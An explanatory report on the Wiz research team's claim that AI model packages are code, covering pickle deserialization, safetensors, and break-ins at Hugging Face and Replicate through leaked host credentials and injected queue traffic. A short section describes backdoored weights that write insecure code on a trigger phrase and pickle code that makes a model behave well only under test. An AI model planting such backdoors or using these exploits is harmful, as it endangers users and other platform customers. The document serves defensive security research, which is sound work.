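# Sagi Tzadik on AI models as code and as a supply-chain risk

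## The claim that AI models are code, and who made it

Sagi Tzadik is a security researcher at Wiz, a company that sells cloud security tools. He looks for flaws that attackers could use to break into other people's computers, and he and his colleagues report them to whoever can fix them. In April 2024 he and four colleagues at Wiz wrote that AI models "in practice are actually code". If they are right, a company that runs a model from an untrusted source should take the same precautions it would take with any other untrusted program. This is an ordinary computer security concern, and it applies however capable the model is. The team demonstrated it with a doctored copy of GPT-2, a small language model that was already old at the time.

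### From cloud databases to AI platforms

Tzadik became known for work on other subjects. *SIGRed* (Tzadik, 2020), written while he was at Check Point, an older security company, described a 17-year-old flaw in Microsoft's Windows DNS Server, software that translates website names into numerical addresses. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, on the industry's severity scale. It was also "wormable", meaning an attack could spread from one server to the next without anyone's help.

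Tzadik seems to have joined Wiz around the middle of 2021, since he said in a January 2022 podcast interview, Screaming in the Cloud's *Find, Fix and Eliminate Cloud Vulnerabilities with Shir Tamari and Company*, that he had been there for six months. Much of the interview was about ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's cloud database Cosmos DB. According to Wiz's page of Tzadik's posts, the flaw gave the team unrestricted access to the databases of several thousand Microsoft customers. Tzadik told the host, Corey Quinn, that the team came across the flaw while trying to catalogue the mistakes customers make when they set up Cosmos DB, so that Wiz's product could warn about them. They switched on one feature after another, noticed one that looked vulnerable, and investigated it.

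Quinn noted that ChaosDB was unusual because a customer could have configured everything correctly and still had its data exposed. The fault was in the provider's tenant isolation, the barriers that keep each customer of a shared service out of the others' data and programs. The group came to specialise in such faults. Tzadik's later posts cover hosted PostgreSQL databases from Google, Microsoft and others, and in 2022 he and his colleague Nir Ohfeld presented the cloud findings in a talk, *Cloudy With a Chance of Vulnerabilities*.

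The AI work grew out of this. When companies began running customers' models on shared machines, the team asked the same question it had asked about databases, whether one customer could get at another's data. Wiz's *Research* page still lists all five people who wrote the April 2024 post under "Vulnerability Research", although the group also has people under "AI Research".

### Models, hubs and shared machines

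An AI model turns an input, such as a question or a recording, into an output, such as an answer or a transcript. Developers train a model by having a computer adjust a very large collection of numbers until the model produces good outputs for many examples. These numbers are called weights, and computers store them in arrays called tensors. Running a trained model on an input is called inference. It requires the weights, code that specifies how to combine them with the input, and usually a configuration file that records the model's dimensions and settings.

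People therefore use the word "model" to mean either the weights alone or the whole package that a developer downloads. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists the contents of a model on the Hugging Face platform as configurations, weights, code and supporting information. Wiz's claim that models are code makes sense only for the package, because the weights are an array of numbers and contain no instructions for a computer to carry out. The team was not making the philosophical point that a neural network is itself a sort of program.

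Hugging Face is the best-known model hub, a website where people publish models and download other people's. The Information reported that 50,000 organizations used it, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Hugging Face is also an AI-as-a-service provider, meaning it stores customers' models and runs them on its own machines. Replicate, a smaller company, does the same. Its users can browse public models, upload their own, train existing ones further, and keep private models that only they can query.

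Customers hand over their models largely because inference on a sizeable model takes a powerful graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once, and many organizations would rather rent one than buy it. Wiz compared the arrangement to renting computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A GPU reserved for one customer's occasional requests is idle most of the day, so providers have good reason to share a pool of GPUs among many customers. Hugging Face's Inference API, which lets visitors try out models in the browser, was a shared service, but its Inference Endpoints promised paying customers dedicated infrastructure. Such platforms often hold valuable material: private models, the data sets behind them, and whatever users type into them.

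### What the claim covers

The claim that AI models are code comes from a Wiz post about how its team broke into Hugging Face's systems with the aim of getting them fixed. The researchers feared that an attacker could use an AI-as-a-service company to reach other customers' data, "since AI models in practice are actually code". This raises the questions of whether the provider runs the model in an isolated environment and whether that environment is isolated enough.

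Elsewhere in the post, the researchers wrote that using an untrusted model is "equivalent to including untrusted code within your application". This statement is the broader of the two because it applies to anyone who downloads a model, whether or not they use a shared platform.

The researchers also split a typical AI system into three components, each open to its own kind of attack. The first is the model, such as Meta's LLaMA or the speech recognizer Whisper. An attacker can feed it inputs designed to make it predict wrongly. The second is the application, the surrounding software that passes inputs to the model and acts on its output. Here even a correct prediction can do damage. For example, if an application pastes the model's output straight into a database query, an attacker who can steer that output can send commands to the database. The third is the inference infrastructure, which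 runs the model in a user's browser or on a provider's servers.

The claim concerns the inference infrastructure. The attacker hides commands in a model package, and the computer that loads the package carries them out. The attack doesn't involve tricking the model or exploiting its answers. The doctored GPT-2 could answer ordinary questions normally while also running commands that followed a secret keyword.

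### The argument

The post does not set its reasoning out formally, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. The packages in which people commonly distribute models can execute code.
2. AI-as-a-service providers accept such packages from any user.
3. Providers run them alongside other customers' data.
4. Providers therefore need the defences they would use against hostile programs.

It is not entirely clear how common executable packages are. The researchers found two dominant formats on Hugging Face. One relied on pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can call functions while a file is loading. The other was safetensors, which holds only tensors and a description of them. At Replicate, customers upload a container, which is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. Wiz's post about Replicate, *The risk in malicious AI models*, says that models "often" come in formats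 that allow code execution. The Hacker News' version, *Replicate AI Service* (2024), changed this to "typically". Neither gives a count. The frequency matters a good deal to a developer deciding whether to trust a particular download, but hardly at all to a provider, because an attacker can choose any executable format the provider accepts.

Providers take uploads from anyone as part of their business. More surprisingly, Hugging Face let users run uploaded pickle files on its servers even when its own scans had marked them as potentially dangerous. Wiz said Hugging Face had to support pickle-based models because so many people used them.

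The argument depends most on the third premise. Outsiders could see that providers ran a shared service, but they could find out how well it separated customers only by trying to breach that separation. After doing so at both Hugging Face and Replicate, Wiz declared its hypothesis about AI providers proved. That claim is too strong for two companies the researchers picked themselves, and it is still too strong with the third they added, the business-software company SAP. Even so, the run of successes is striking, and hosting AI was the main business of two of the three companies.

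Cloud companies routinely run strangers' programs without being thought reckless, because they know the programs may be hostile and build their systems accordingly. The Wiz researchers made the comparison with cloud computing themselves, but in their view many users of AI did not know that a model could be hostile too. These users treated models as black boxes and had few tools for checking them. After Replicate, Wiz wrote that there seemed to be "a pattern" of organizations running models from untrusted sources. The team proposed the conventional remedy of running such models in a sandbox, a restricted environment built on the assumption that the program inside may be hostile.

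The underlying weakness was not new either. The researchers called it "relatively well-known" that the pickle file format is unsafe, and pointed out that Python's documentation warns about it. Their contribution was to examine this weakness on platforms where thousands of customers kept their private work.

The third premise doesn't apply to people who run models on their own equipment, but a model they load can still harm them. Elizabeth Montalbano, who covered the Replicate finding for the trade publication Dark Reading, relayed the researchers' warning that running untrusted models on a workstation or company server could harm AI teams.

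### The posts and talks

Wiz published the Hugging Face post at the beginning of April 2024 and discussed it on its podcast on 4 April, in Crying Out Cloud's *CROC Talks* (2024). It published the Replicate post in late May, repeating the sentence about code word for word. Wiz says it told Replicate about the flaw in January 2024. Montalbano gives January 2023, which looks like a mistake, since Wiz wrote that its investigations of AI providers took place in "recent months".

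On 24 June 2024, Wiz published *Probllama*, a post about Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. It belongs to the same campaign but supports the claim less directly, because the attack exploited a mistake in how Ollama handled the description that accompanies a model. A correctly written program would have been safe from it. The researchers complained more broadly that new AI tools often reach the market without basic protections such as a login.

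Tzadik and his colleague Hillai Ben-Sasson then presented the platform research at Black Hat in Las Vegas on 7 August 2024, in a talk titled *Isolation or Hallucination* (Wiz, 2024). According to the abstract, the risk went beyond theft, because with permission to write to these services as well as read from them, they could have planted hidden behaviour in popular models and so reached the people who used them. They presented the Hugging Face and Replicate work again at the RSA Conference in San Francisco on 29 April 2025, under the title *The Problem with AI Cloud* (2025). Ben-Sasson and another Wiz employee, Dan Segev, were on the programme for a follow-up at the same conference in March 2026, which looked back on two years of hacking AI infrastructure. Wiz (2026) did not list Tzadik for that talk.

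### Who said what

The most headline-friendly version of the claim, "AI models are actually code", comes from Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz and its chief technology officer at the time. He also led the research group, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Ami Luttwak*. Luttwak made the claim to Montalbano in May 2024, adding that users should verify where a model comes from and scan it for malicious contents, as they would with any code. He also advised moving production systems to safetensors. His wording leaves out the "in practice" of the April post, which matters because changing the file format would achieve nothing if every model were code in the dangerous sense. Luttwak's own advice assumes that some models can be distributed without executable instructions.

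Luttwak and Ben-Sasson are again the ones quoted in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), the fullest press account of the Black Hat talk. Tzadik took part in the interview but is not quoted. Ben-Sasson said the researchers had gained access to "millions of confidential AI artifacts", and Luttwak argued that containers are too weak a barrier between customers. When the Hugging Face story broke, Luttwak and Shir Tamari, the head of research, explained it to The Information, and Tamari discussed it on the company podcast.

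Some of this reflects how Wiz does business. Tamari said on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud in 2022 that Wiz's marketing division helps the researchers get press coverage, and that their findings feed into the product Wiz sells. Hugging Face began using Wiz's scanning software around the time of the research. Readers may therefore want to discount the more sweeping language, but they have little reason to doubt the break-ins, since Hugging Face and Replicate each published their own account.

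The Hacker News' *RCE Vulnerability* (2024), an article on the Ollama flaw, quotes Tzadik by name. Both quotations are about Ollama, and they match sentences in Wiz's post almost exactly, so the site probably took them from there. The 2022 podcast is the only interview in which he speaks for himself at any length, and AI models do not come up in it. He seems not to have claimed individually that models are code, unless he did so on stage, and the abstracts of the two talks do not show which speaker presented which material. He made the claim as a co-author. He is listed first of five at the foot of the Hugging Face post, ahead of Tamari, Ohfeld, Ronen Shustin and Ben-Sasson, and Montalbano credits the Replicate post to Tamari and him.

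## How loading a model can run code, and what safer formats change

Wiz bases its argument on the premise that the packages used to distribute models can execute code. In the attack on Hugging Face, the code was in a pickle file, so the premise depends first on what happens when Python loads one.

### How pickle works

In memory, a trained model is a structure of Python objects such as tensors, lists, layer names and settings. Saving the model turns this structure into a sequence of bytes (serialization), and loading it rebuilds the structure from those bytes (deserialization). Python's pickle module does both. According to *Never a dill moment* (2021), a blog post by the New York security company Trail of Bits, developers adopted pickle because it comes with Python, handles custom objects and lets them stop a training run and resume it later.

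The saved file is a list of instructions for building the objects. A comment in Python's source code defines a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". This machine is a small interpreter inside Python that carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one called STOP. It puts values on a stack and keeps those it will use again in a second store called the memo. It has no instructions for loops, conditionals or arithmetic.

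Pickle's language is limited, but two of its instructions, GLOBAL and REDUCE, are dangerous. GLOBAL fetches a function or class by name from the Python software on the computer. REDUCE calls a function with arguments from the stack. Pickle needs them because Python can rebuild many objects only by calling the function that makes them. But by default the interpreter fetches any function named in the file, even one that has nothing to do with rebuilding objects.

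Suppose someone writes a pickle file that does nothing except print the word "hello". Loading it goes like this:

1. The interpreter reads a GLOBAL instruction with the name `print`, finds Python's ordinary printing function and puts it on the stack.
2. It reads the text "hello" and puts that on the stack as the function's argument.
3. It reads REDUCE, takes the function and the argument off the stack, and calls the function. The word "hello" appears on the screen.
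4. It puts the function's result on the stack, reads STOP, and returns whatever is on top of the stack as the contents of the file.

The user wanted only the contents, and the printing happened on the way to them.

The file holds only the name of the printing function, not its code. According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, pickle always stores functions this way. This gives little protection, because Python includes functions that run any text as a program or pass it to the operating system as a command. If one of those replaces `print`, loading the file can do anything the user who loads it could do.

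The extra instructions don't have to affect the rest of the file. Trail of Bits took a pickle that held a short list, inserted a command to print a greeting, and loaded the result. Python printed the greeting and then returned the list intact. A model altered in the same way can still work normally, so testing it on a few questions won't reveal the change.

### What people knew before Wiz

The Python documentation includes the warning "only unpickle data you trust". Trail of Bits applied this warning to AI in March 2021. The company had already written to the maintainers of PyTorch, a popular neural network library whose users commonly saved models with pickle. They replied within two days that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking whether a third party's model was trustworthy. That August, Harmon, Sultanik and colleagues (2021) presented *Never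 a Dill Moment*, on the same subject, at the AI Village of the DEF CON hacker conference.

Trail of Bits anticipated Wiz's attack in its post. It warned that if a cloud service that ran users' models, such as Microsoft's Azure ML, did not keep users' jobs properly apart, a malicious model might steal other users' models. Three years later, Tzadik and his colleagues tested this separation on live services and found it inadequate.

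### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face started safetensors because it needed a way to share weights that couldn't execute code, according to its April 2026 announcement, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*. In the file layout described by the library's documentation, Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the first 8 bytes store the length of the header. The header follows in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the rest of the file is the raw numbers.

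Take a tensor named "w" with two rows and two columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number takes up 4 bytes, so the four of them take up 16. The header could be:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

This line is 57 bytes long, so the first 8 bytes of the file hold the number 57, and the whole file is 8 + 57 + 16 = 81 bytes. "F32" is the number type, which uses 4 bytes per number, and "[2,2]" is the shape. The offsets count from the start of the raw numbers, so the tensor begins at byte 0 and ends just before byte 16. The loader can check that the type and shape match the offsets, since 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 − 0. It then treats those 16 bytes as four numbers.

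The file contains no instructions. The format has no equivalent of GLOBAL or REDUCE, and if someone named the tensor "print", the loader would treat the word as a label. The drawback is that the file also doesn't specify what to do with the numbers, so that information has to come from software the user already has or from code that accompanies the weights.

### The 2023 audit

A format without instructions still needs a program to read it, and that program can have bugs. In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library on behalf of itself, Hugging Face and the AI company Stability AI. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) report in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* that two consultants spent 20 to 24 March on the library and the code that connects it to Python. Among other things, the consultants looked for ways a crafted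 file could run code or crash the program.

The auditors rated none of their ten findings high in severity. They rated three medium, three low and three informational, and left one unrated. They reported no way for a safetensors file to run code through the loader. They emphasized that the loader accepted extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a second model in another format, and two programs could then read the same file as different models. To illustrate this, the auditors made their report both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject such files.

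The finding without a severity rating did involve running code. Hugging Face's script for converting PyTorch models to safetensors had to load the old pickle file first, and it did so without restrictions. A user who converted a suspicious model to make it safe could therefore run the malicious code. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, and the auditors counted this among the nine resolved findings, although a user can still choose to proceed and run the code. The tenth finding concerned tensors of size zero, which Hugging Face continued to allow because PyTorch produces them.

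The three organizations announced the result in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The auditors, Dahlgren and colleagues, were more reserved. They rated the library's memory safety "strong" but its handling of input data "weak", and cautioned that a review of fixed length can't find everything. Their results do support the narrower claim that the format gives a file no built-in way to run code.

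Hugging Face wrote in April 2026 that Safetensors had since become the default format for distributing models on the Hub. The project was then joining the PyTorch Foundation.

### Hugging Face's middle course

Hugging Face could have removed much of the danger by banning pickle files. In its reply to Wiz's research, the company wrote that it had considered a ban and doing nothing, but had chosen a middle ground "for now". It did not want to take pickle away from the many users who needed it only for tests or other low-risk work. It scanned uploads, put warnings on files that looked dangerous, documented the risks and promoted safetensors. It also separated and strengthened the parts of its system that ran models.

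The warnings were for people deciding whether to download a file. They did little to protect Hugging Face's own servers, which at the time of the research still ran files that the scanners had flagged. On those servers, the company relied on isolating models from one another, and Wiz got past that isolation. Hugging Face said it had fixed all the issues related to the attack. It also complained that other open-source projects and large technology and security firms had been "largely silent" about solutions, and warned that it might drop support for pickle.

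The company advised users to keep pickle out of production systems, switch to safetensors and download only from contributors they trusted. Luttwak gave the same advice about production systems a few weeks later. In their April post, Tzadik and his colleagues made no such explicit recommendation, but they told anyone who runs other people's models to use a sandbox. The two pieces of advice suit different readers, because a developer can choose which format to load, while a provider that accepts several formats leaves that choice to its customers.

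### Restricted loading and scanning

Someone who must keep using pickle can limit which functions the interpreter may fetch. The Python documentation shows how to write a loader that accepts only a short list of permitted names. This loader would reject the "hello" file at the first step, because `print` is not on the list. Python's developers advise choosing the permitted names carefully, since the protection depends on them.

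PyTorch has a restricted mode of this sort, called `weights_only`. The safetensors auditors recommended it for the conversion script in 2023, and PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025, which protects many people who have never heard of pickle. But in April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that in versions up to 2.5.1 a crafted file could run code even with the restriction on. Trail of Bits had written in 2021 that protections of this kind "can almost always be circumvented". A restricted loader is much better than an unrestricted one, but it still has to restrict the function calls that pickle allows, whereas safetensors has none.

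Scanning is harder, because a file has to be checked before anyone loads it. Trail of Bits' tool, Fickling, works out what a pickle would do without running it. Even when it finds nothing suspicious, it prints a warning that the file may be unsafe and should not be loaded if it comes from an untrusted source. A scanner that looks for known dangerous functions will miss an attack that uses a function its developers did not think of. A scan can therefore give good reason to reject a file, but only weak reason to trust one.

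### Custom loading code

Even if everyone abandoned pickle, some models would still come with ordinary programs. Replicate's containers, for example, hold code whatever format the weights are in. On Hugging Face, the code is usually a Python script that accompanies the weights. When a model has a well-known design, a configuration file is enough, because the user's software already includes the code for that design. A model with a new kind of layer needs new code, which its developers generally supply.

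Hugging Face's transformers library, which many people use to load models, runs these scripts if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The scripts can then do anything the user's other programs can do. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example program that loads DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, with the option on.

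They also counted how many repositories (the folders in which developers publish models) come with such code:

| Platform | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

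Custom code is therefore the exception on the three large platforms, though the figures are rough. The researchers identified it on those platforms by tags and file names, so they may have included scripts that a model doesn't need. They also counted every repository equally, whether it held an obscure experiment or DeepSeek-R1, so the share of repositories with custom code could be far from the share of downloads. The number of new repositories with custom code on Hugging Face rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

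Scanners made for model files are not much use for checking the scripts that come with a model. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them, including PickleScan, on the repositories they had collected. The tools reported nothing in the code that could run during loading, but they mostly inspect saved model files and don't analyse the scripts. The study also indicates that pickle is still in use. Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns, flagged 1,691 repositories when the researchers ran it on the Hugging Face scripts. About two thirds of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialization, the category that includes pickle. A user can therefore choose a model with safetensors weights and still run a script that loads a pickle.

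"Models are code" is literally true of pickle files and custom scripts. Python runs them by design, and no software update will prevent that without removing a feature people use.

### Data files that exploit a faulty program

A file without instructions can still do harm if the program that reads it has a bug. In May 2026 the security company Cyera announced such a bug in Ollama, a program for running models locally. Tzadik's team had found a different flaw in Ollama two years earlier. The new bug, CVE-2026-7482, got its nickname from Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026). It involved GGUF, a common format for the weights of local models. Like a safetensors file, a GGUF file includes a declared size for each tensor.

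Ollama did not check that statement, so if a file declared a tensor larger than the data it contained, Ollama read past the end of the data into whatever else was in its memory. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, that memory could include passwords for other services and the conversations of other people using the same server. An attacker could then retrieve this data.

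Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet and rated the flaw 9.1 out of 10, while the NVD entry lists a score of 8.8. Cyera also wrote that Ollama accepts connections from other computers by default. According to the NVD entry, it accepts only local connections unless someone changes a setting, as many people do. The NVD entry is more specific about the settings and probably right. If so, someone running Ollama on a laptop with the default settings was in much less danger than Cyera's advisory implies.

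The claim that models are code does not fit this case, because the malicious file contained no commands and the attacker obtained data without running any. This flaw, unlike pickle's, could be fixed without changing the format. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482*, the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, Ollama's developers corrected the program, which now compares the declared sizes with the length of the file.

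The safetensors auditors had found nearly the same mistake in 2023, when the loader failed to check the declared positions of tensors against the amount of data. That mistake caused a crash, because the library is written in Rust, which stopped the program when it tried to read beyond the data. Safetensors was safer here because of how its developers had written the loader, as well as the simplicity of the format. Other programs may be written less carefully. Underhill (2026), at *DEF CON 34*, reported ten vulnerabilities, including critical memory errors, in llama.cpp, another program for running local models.

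Wiz's advice to isolate untrusted models is still useful against such bugs, even though its slogan is inaccurate. If the program that opens an untrusted file has no passwords or other users' conversations in its memory, the bug has little to expose. Avoiding pickle also doesn't guarantee that a file is clean. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious models in a non-pickle format, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

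### Harmful behaviour in the weights

A model can also do harm through what it learned in training. Suppose someone trains a model to write insecure software whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. This behaviour comes from the weights, and converting the model to safetensors copies them exactly. The new file is safe to load, but the model still writes insecure software when the phrase appears.

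The safetensors library was never meant to protect against harmful weights. Dahlgren and colleagues noted that it doesn't check whether the values in a tensor are ordinary numbers, and Hugging Face responded by documenting this. A stricter loader could reject infinities, but it could not identify harmful weights, because each is an ordinary number and the harmful behaviour comes from many weights working together.

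The format matters if the tampering happens during loading. Trail of Bits pointed out that code in a pickle could alter a model's weights as it loads, depending on the time of day or the computer's name, so a model that behaved well in testing would misbehave elsewhere. Safetensors prevents this, but it doesn't protect against someone altering the weights before saving them.

The claim that models are code is about the package and does not extend to harm from a model's answers. Weights can't open a file or contact another computer unless the surrounding software acts on the model's output. A sandbox also does little against harmful answers, because the answers have to leave the sandbox for the model to be useful.

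## How a hostile model reached other customers' data

On a shared platform, a hostile model's code starts out inside one customer's container. It can harm other customers only if it reaches something they also depend on, which tenant isolation is meant to prevent.

### The layers of a shared platform

A container has its own files and its own view of the computer, but it normally shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to memory, files and devices. Hugging Face and Replicate manage their containers with Kubernetes, a program that starts and stops containers across many machines. Kubernetes groups containers that work together into pods, and the containers in a pod share a network. One host can run pods for many customers. Kubernetes manages a set of hosts together as a cluster.

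The host also has credentials that prove its identity to the cluster and to the cloud company that owns the machine. Databases, queues and other services elsewhere on the internal network may handle every customer's work. A hostile program can therefore reach other customers' data by breaking out of its container and taking over the host, or by staying inside the container and misusing a credential or service that the platform's engineers left accessible.

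### Hugging Face

The researchers copied GPT-2 and its configuration file so that Hugging Face's servers could run the model. They altered the copy so that loading its pickle file ran their code, uploaded it as a private model, and sent it a question through the Inference API. Their code ran in a pod on a cluster hosted by Amazon.

Amazon gives each rented machine a metadata service, an internal address where programs can look up facts about the machine and collect its cloud credentials. The host needs this service and a customer's model does not, but the container could still use it, which let the researchers take on the host's identity.

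With that identity they could get a host's permissions inside the cluster, provided they knew the cluster's name. They failed to guess it, but then noticed that the host's identity could, by default, look up descriptions of the company's machines, which included the name. They could now list the pods in the cluster and read some of its secrets (stored passwords and keys). Wiz wrote that these secrets let the team move further through the cluster, and that an attacker could have reached other customers' models.

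The post does not describe anyone opening a customer's model. Luttwak said in a 2024 CyberWire podcast interview, *Exposing AI's Achilles heel*, that the researchers usually try not to touch customers' data. Ben-Sasson's figure of "millions of confidential AI artifacts", which also covers SAP's platform, may therefore describe what the team could access more than what it looked at.

Wiz advised using the newer version of Amazon's metadata service and limiting how many network steps its replies can travel, so that they reach the host but expire before reaching a container. Hugging Face said it had fixed the problems and acknowledged "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments". According to Wiz, Hugging Face was undergoing its annual penetration test, in which testers try to break in, and would use it to check the fixes.

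### Replicate

The researchers didn't need pickle at Replicate, because every model there is a container, which always includes code. They used Cog, the company's packaging tool, to build a container with hostile code, and uploaded it.

Replicate had blocked the method that worked at Hugging Face. The researchers' pod had no Kubernetes account attached, so they could not send commands to the cluster, and it lacked the privileges that would have made the host easy to reach. But their container shared its network with another container in the same pod. That second container had an open connection to a Redis server, a fast data store that Replicate used as a central queue for customers' requests.

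The server required a password, which the researchers did not have, but the neighbouring container had already logged in and its traffic was unencrypted. The researchers' container had enough control over the shared network to read this traffic and insert messages, which the server accepted as coming from the neighbouring container. Wiz remarked that development teams often don't realise that containers in a pod share a network.

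Each request in the queue included the customer's prompt, the model it was for, and some information about the customer. To avoid interfering with other customers, the researchers planned their test around a request from a second account of their own. They obtained the prompt and the model's output, and showed that they could change the output before it reached the user. An attacker could have done the same to other customers, for example by altering answers that a company used to help make decisions.

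In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, Replicate's Nick Stenning writes that the company fully mitigated the flaw within 24 hours of Wiz's report in January 2024. Replicate encrypted all internal traffic and removed some network privileges from the containers that run models. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### Wiz's recommendations and PEACH

The researchers advise sandboxing untrusted models, but a sandbox also has to keep the model from collecting the host's credentials, which Hugging Face's did not. Wiz also recommended that internal services require authentication, after finding that any customer's code could overwrite a shared store of container images at Hugging Face. But Replicate's queue already required a password, so internal services also need encryption and separate networks.

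For a more systematic approach, Wiz pointed to PEACH, a framework it had developed from its work on cloud services. Engineers first list the parts of a service that customers can use, how complex each one is, and whether customers share it. Then they identify the barriers between customers and judge how well the company has built them. Wiz's *Modeling Tenant Isolation* gives five factors for judging the barriers, and their initials spell PEACH. The last column below applies these factors to the two break-ins, which Wiz's posts do not do.

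| Factor | What it requires | A failure at the AI platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Customers' programs and hosts have as few permissions as possible | Replicate's model containers could interfere with network traffic |
| Encryption | Each customer's data has its own key, in storage and in transit | Requests at Replicate travelled unencrypted |
| Authentication | Each customer's link to the central systems has its own key | One login at Replicate gave access to many customers' requests |
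| Connectivity | Programs can reach only approved machines and services | A model at Hugging Face could reach the host's metadata service |
| Hygiene | No keys, code or logs that would help an intruder lie within reach | Secrets at Hugging Face allowed movement through the cluster |

If the review finds weaknesses, a company can simplify what customers can do, strengthen the barriers, or give each customer a separate copy of a shared component. Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation* says containers are usually enough for simple interfaces, such as a data-entry form, but are not enough on their own for complex ones. By that standard, a service that runs any program a customer uploads needs more than a container. Wiz also warns against "over-isolation" and says a company has to consider its budget and the sensitivity of its data when deciding how much separation to use.

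PEACH is Wiz's own framework, although people at Google, Netflix and IBM, among others, commented on it during development. It helps engineers find weak points but does not measure how likely a break-in is.

### Testing the view that containers are too weak

Luttwak drew a stronger conclusion from the research, telling TechTarget that containers are "not a secure enough barrier" between customers because companies often misconfigure them and researchers keep finding ways around them.

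The two break-ins support the point about misconfiguration, but they are weaker evidence about the container itself. Wiz's summary of the Hugging Face attack mentions "container escape techniques", but the steps it describes relied on credentials the container could already reach. At Replicate, the team did not leave the pod. Better engineering around the same containers could have stopped both attacks.

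Later work on a flaw in NVIDIA's software provides a better test. The Wiz team had noticed that AI providers often run several customers' containers on one GPU, and wondered whether the shared chip could leak data between customers. While investigating, they found the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs, and set the original question aside. The toolkit does some of its work on the host, with the host's privileges, before the usual restrictions on a container take effect. A mistake in this work let a specially made container access all the host's files and from there take control of the machine.

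Wiz reported the flaw, CVE-2024-0132, on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a patch on 26 September. NVIDIA then found that the patch was incomplete and issued another. Wiz held back the technical details until 2025, when it published them in a post by Tzadik and five colleagues.

An attacker needed only to supply the container, which many AI providers let customers do. In the conference talk *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Tzadik's colleagues Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) described using the flaw against more than ten cloud providers and compared three in detail.

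At Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft service, the researchers got out of their container but could not reach other customers' data. Replicate had closed the route through the shared network after the 2024 report, but its customers' requests still went through one central queue, and the researchers found the password for it among the host's files. This time the intrusion alerted the defenders. The talk's summary describes the exposure as limited, but it was limited only compared with what happened at DigitalOcean. According to Ben-Sasson and Riancho, an attacker at Replicate could have read and interfered with prompts and predictions for both private and public models.

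On Paperspace, DigitalOcean's AI platform, the host held powerful Kubernetes credentials. These gave the researchers control over a cluster of more than 700 machines, which let them access source code and customers' models and secrets.

The flaw was the same each time, so the outcome depended on what lay outside the container. The abstract for a later version of the talk, SecTor's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), also attributes the differences to the providers' architecture and security practices. According to Microsoft, Azure's service runs each customer's group of containers in its own virtual machine, so a program that escapes its container is still confined to a machine holding only that customer's work. This is probably the main reason Azure had the better result. The comparison can't confirm this, though, because the speakers chose three contrasting cases and the services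 differed in many other ways.

### What virtual machines and gVisor add

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates the virtual machines running on one physical machine, so an attacker who takes over the kernel of one still has to defeat the hypervisor to reach the others. Luttwak told CyberWire that escapes from virtual machines are "very, very rare", whereas people regularly find flaws in containers and in the Linux kernel they share. Microsoft's *What is Azure Container Instances?* similarly notes that the industry has not historically considered containers secure enough for customers who may be hostile to each other.

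Independent tests in 2026 also found that platforms relying only on containers were much less secure than those that put every container inside a virtual machine. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the tests, in which SemiAnalysis, an AI and semiconductor research firm, examined 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs. At several companies, the testers escaped from a container through another NVIDIA flaw, which Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* had described a year earlier and NVIDIA had already fixed. They reached the virtual machine around the container but did not try to break out of it, so the tests did not measure how strong that extra barrier was.

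Virtual machines don't remove the dangers of shared credentials and services. In *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications*, Wiz found that each customer's program in the ChaosDB case had probably run in a container inside a virtual machine. The attack still worked, partly because the virtual machine had access to a shared administrator certificate. Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* described an earlier set of flaws in Azure Container Instances that could have let one customer run code in others' containers. Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld (2026), in *Push-Pull-Pwn*, reported gaining access across customers on the same service through a weakness involving its store of container images. Azure's good result against the NVIDIA flaw covers only one kind of attack and doesn't show that the service was secure in general.

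Separate virtual machines also need more memory, because each runs its own operating system, and Microsoft says containers start significantly faster. Microsoft also says its service can start a container in seconds while isolating it as well as a virtual machine would, which suggests that engineering can reduce the delay. But Microsoft's page lists GPU support only as a preview. A provider that goes further and reserves a physical machine and its GPU for each customer loses the savings from sharing expensive chips.

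Google's gVisor puts a layer between a container and the host's kernel and limits the requests the container can make to the kernel. Luttwak considered it less secure than a full virtual machine, but said a company could adopt it without redesigning its whole system. Wiz confirmed that the NVIDIA flaw also affected gVisor and could expose the host's files to a sandboxed container, though the final step to controlling the host did not always work without changes.

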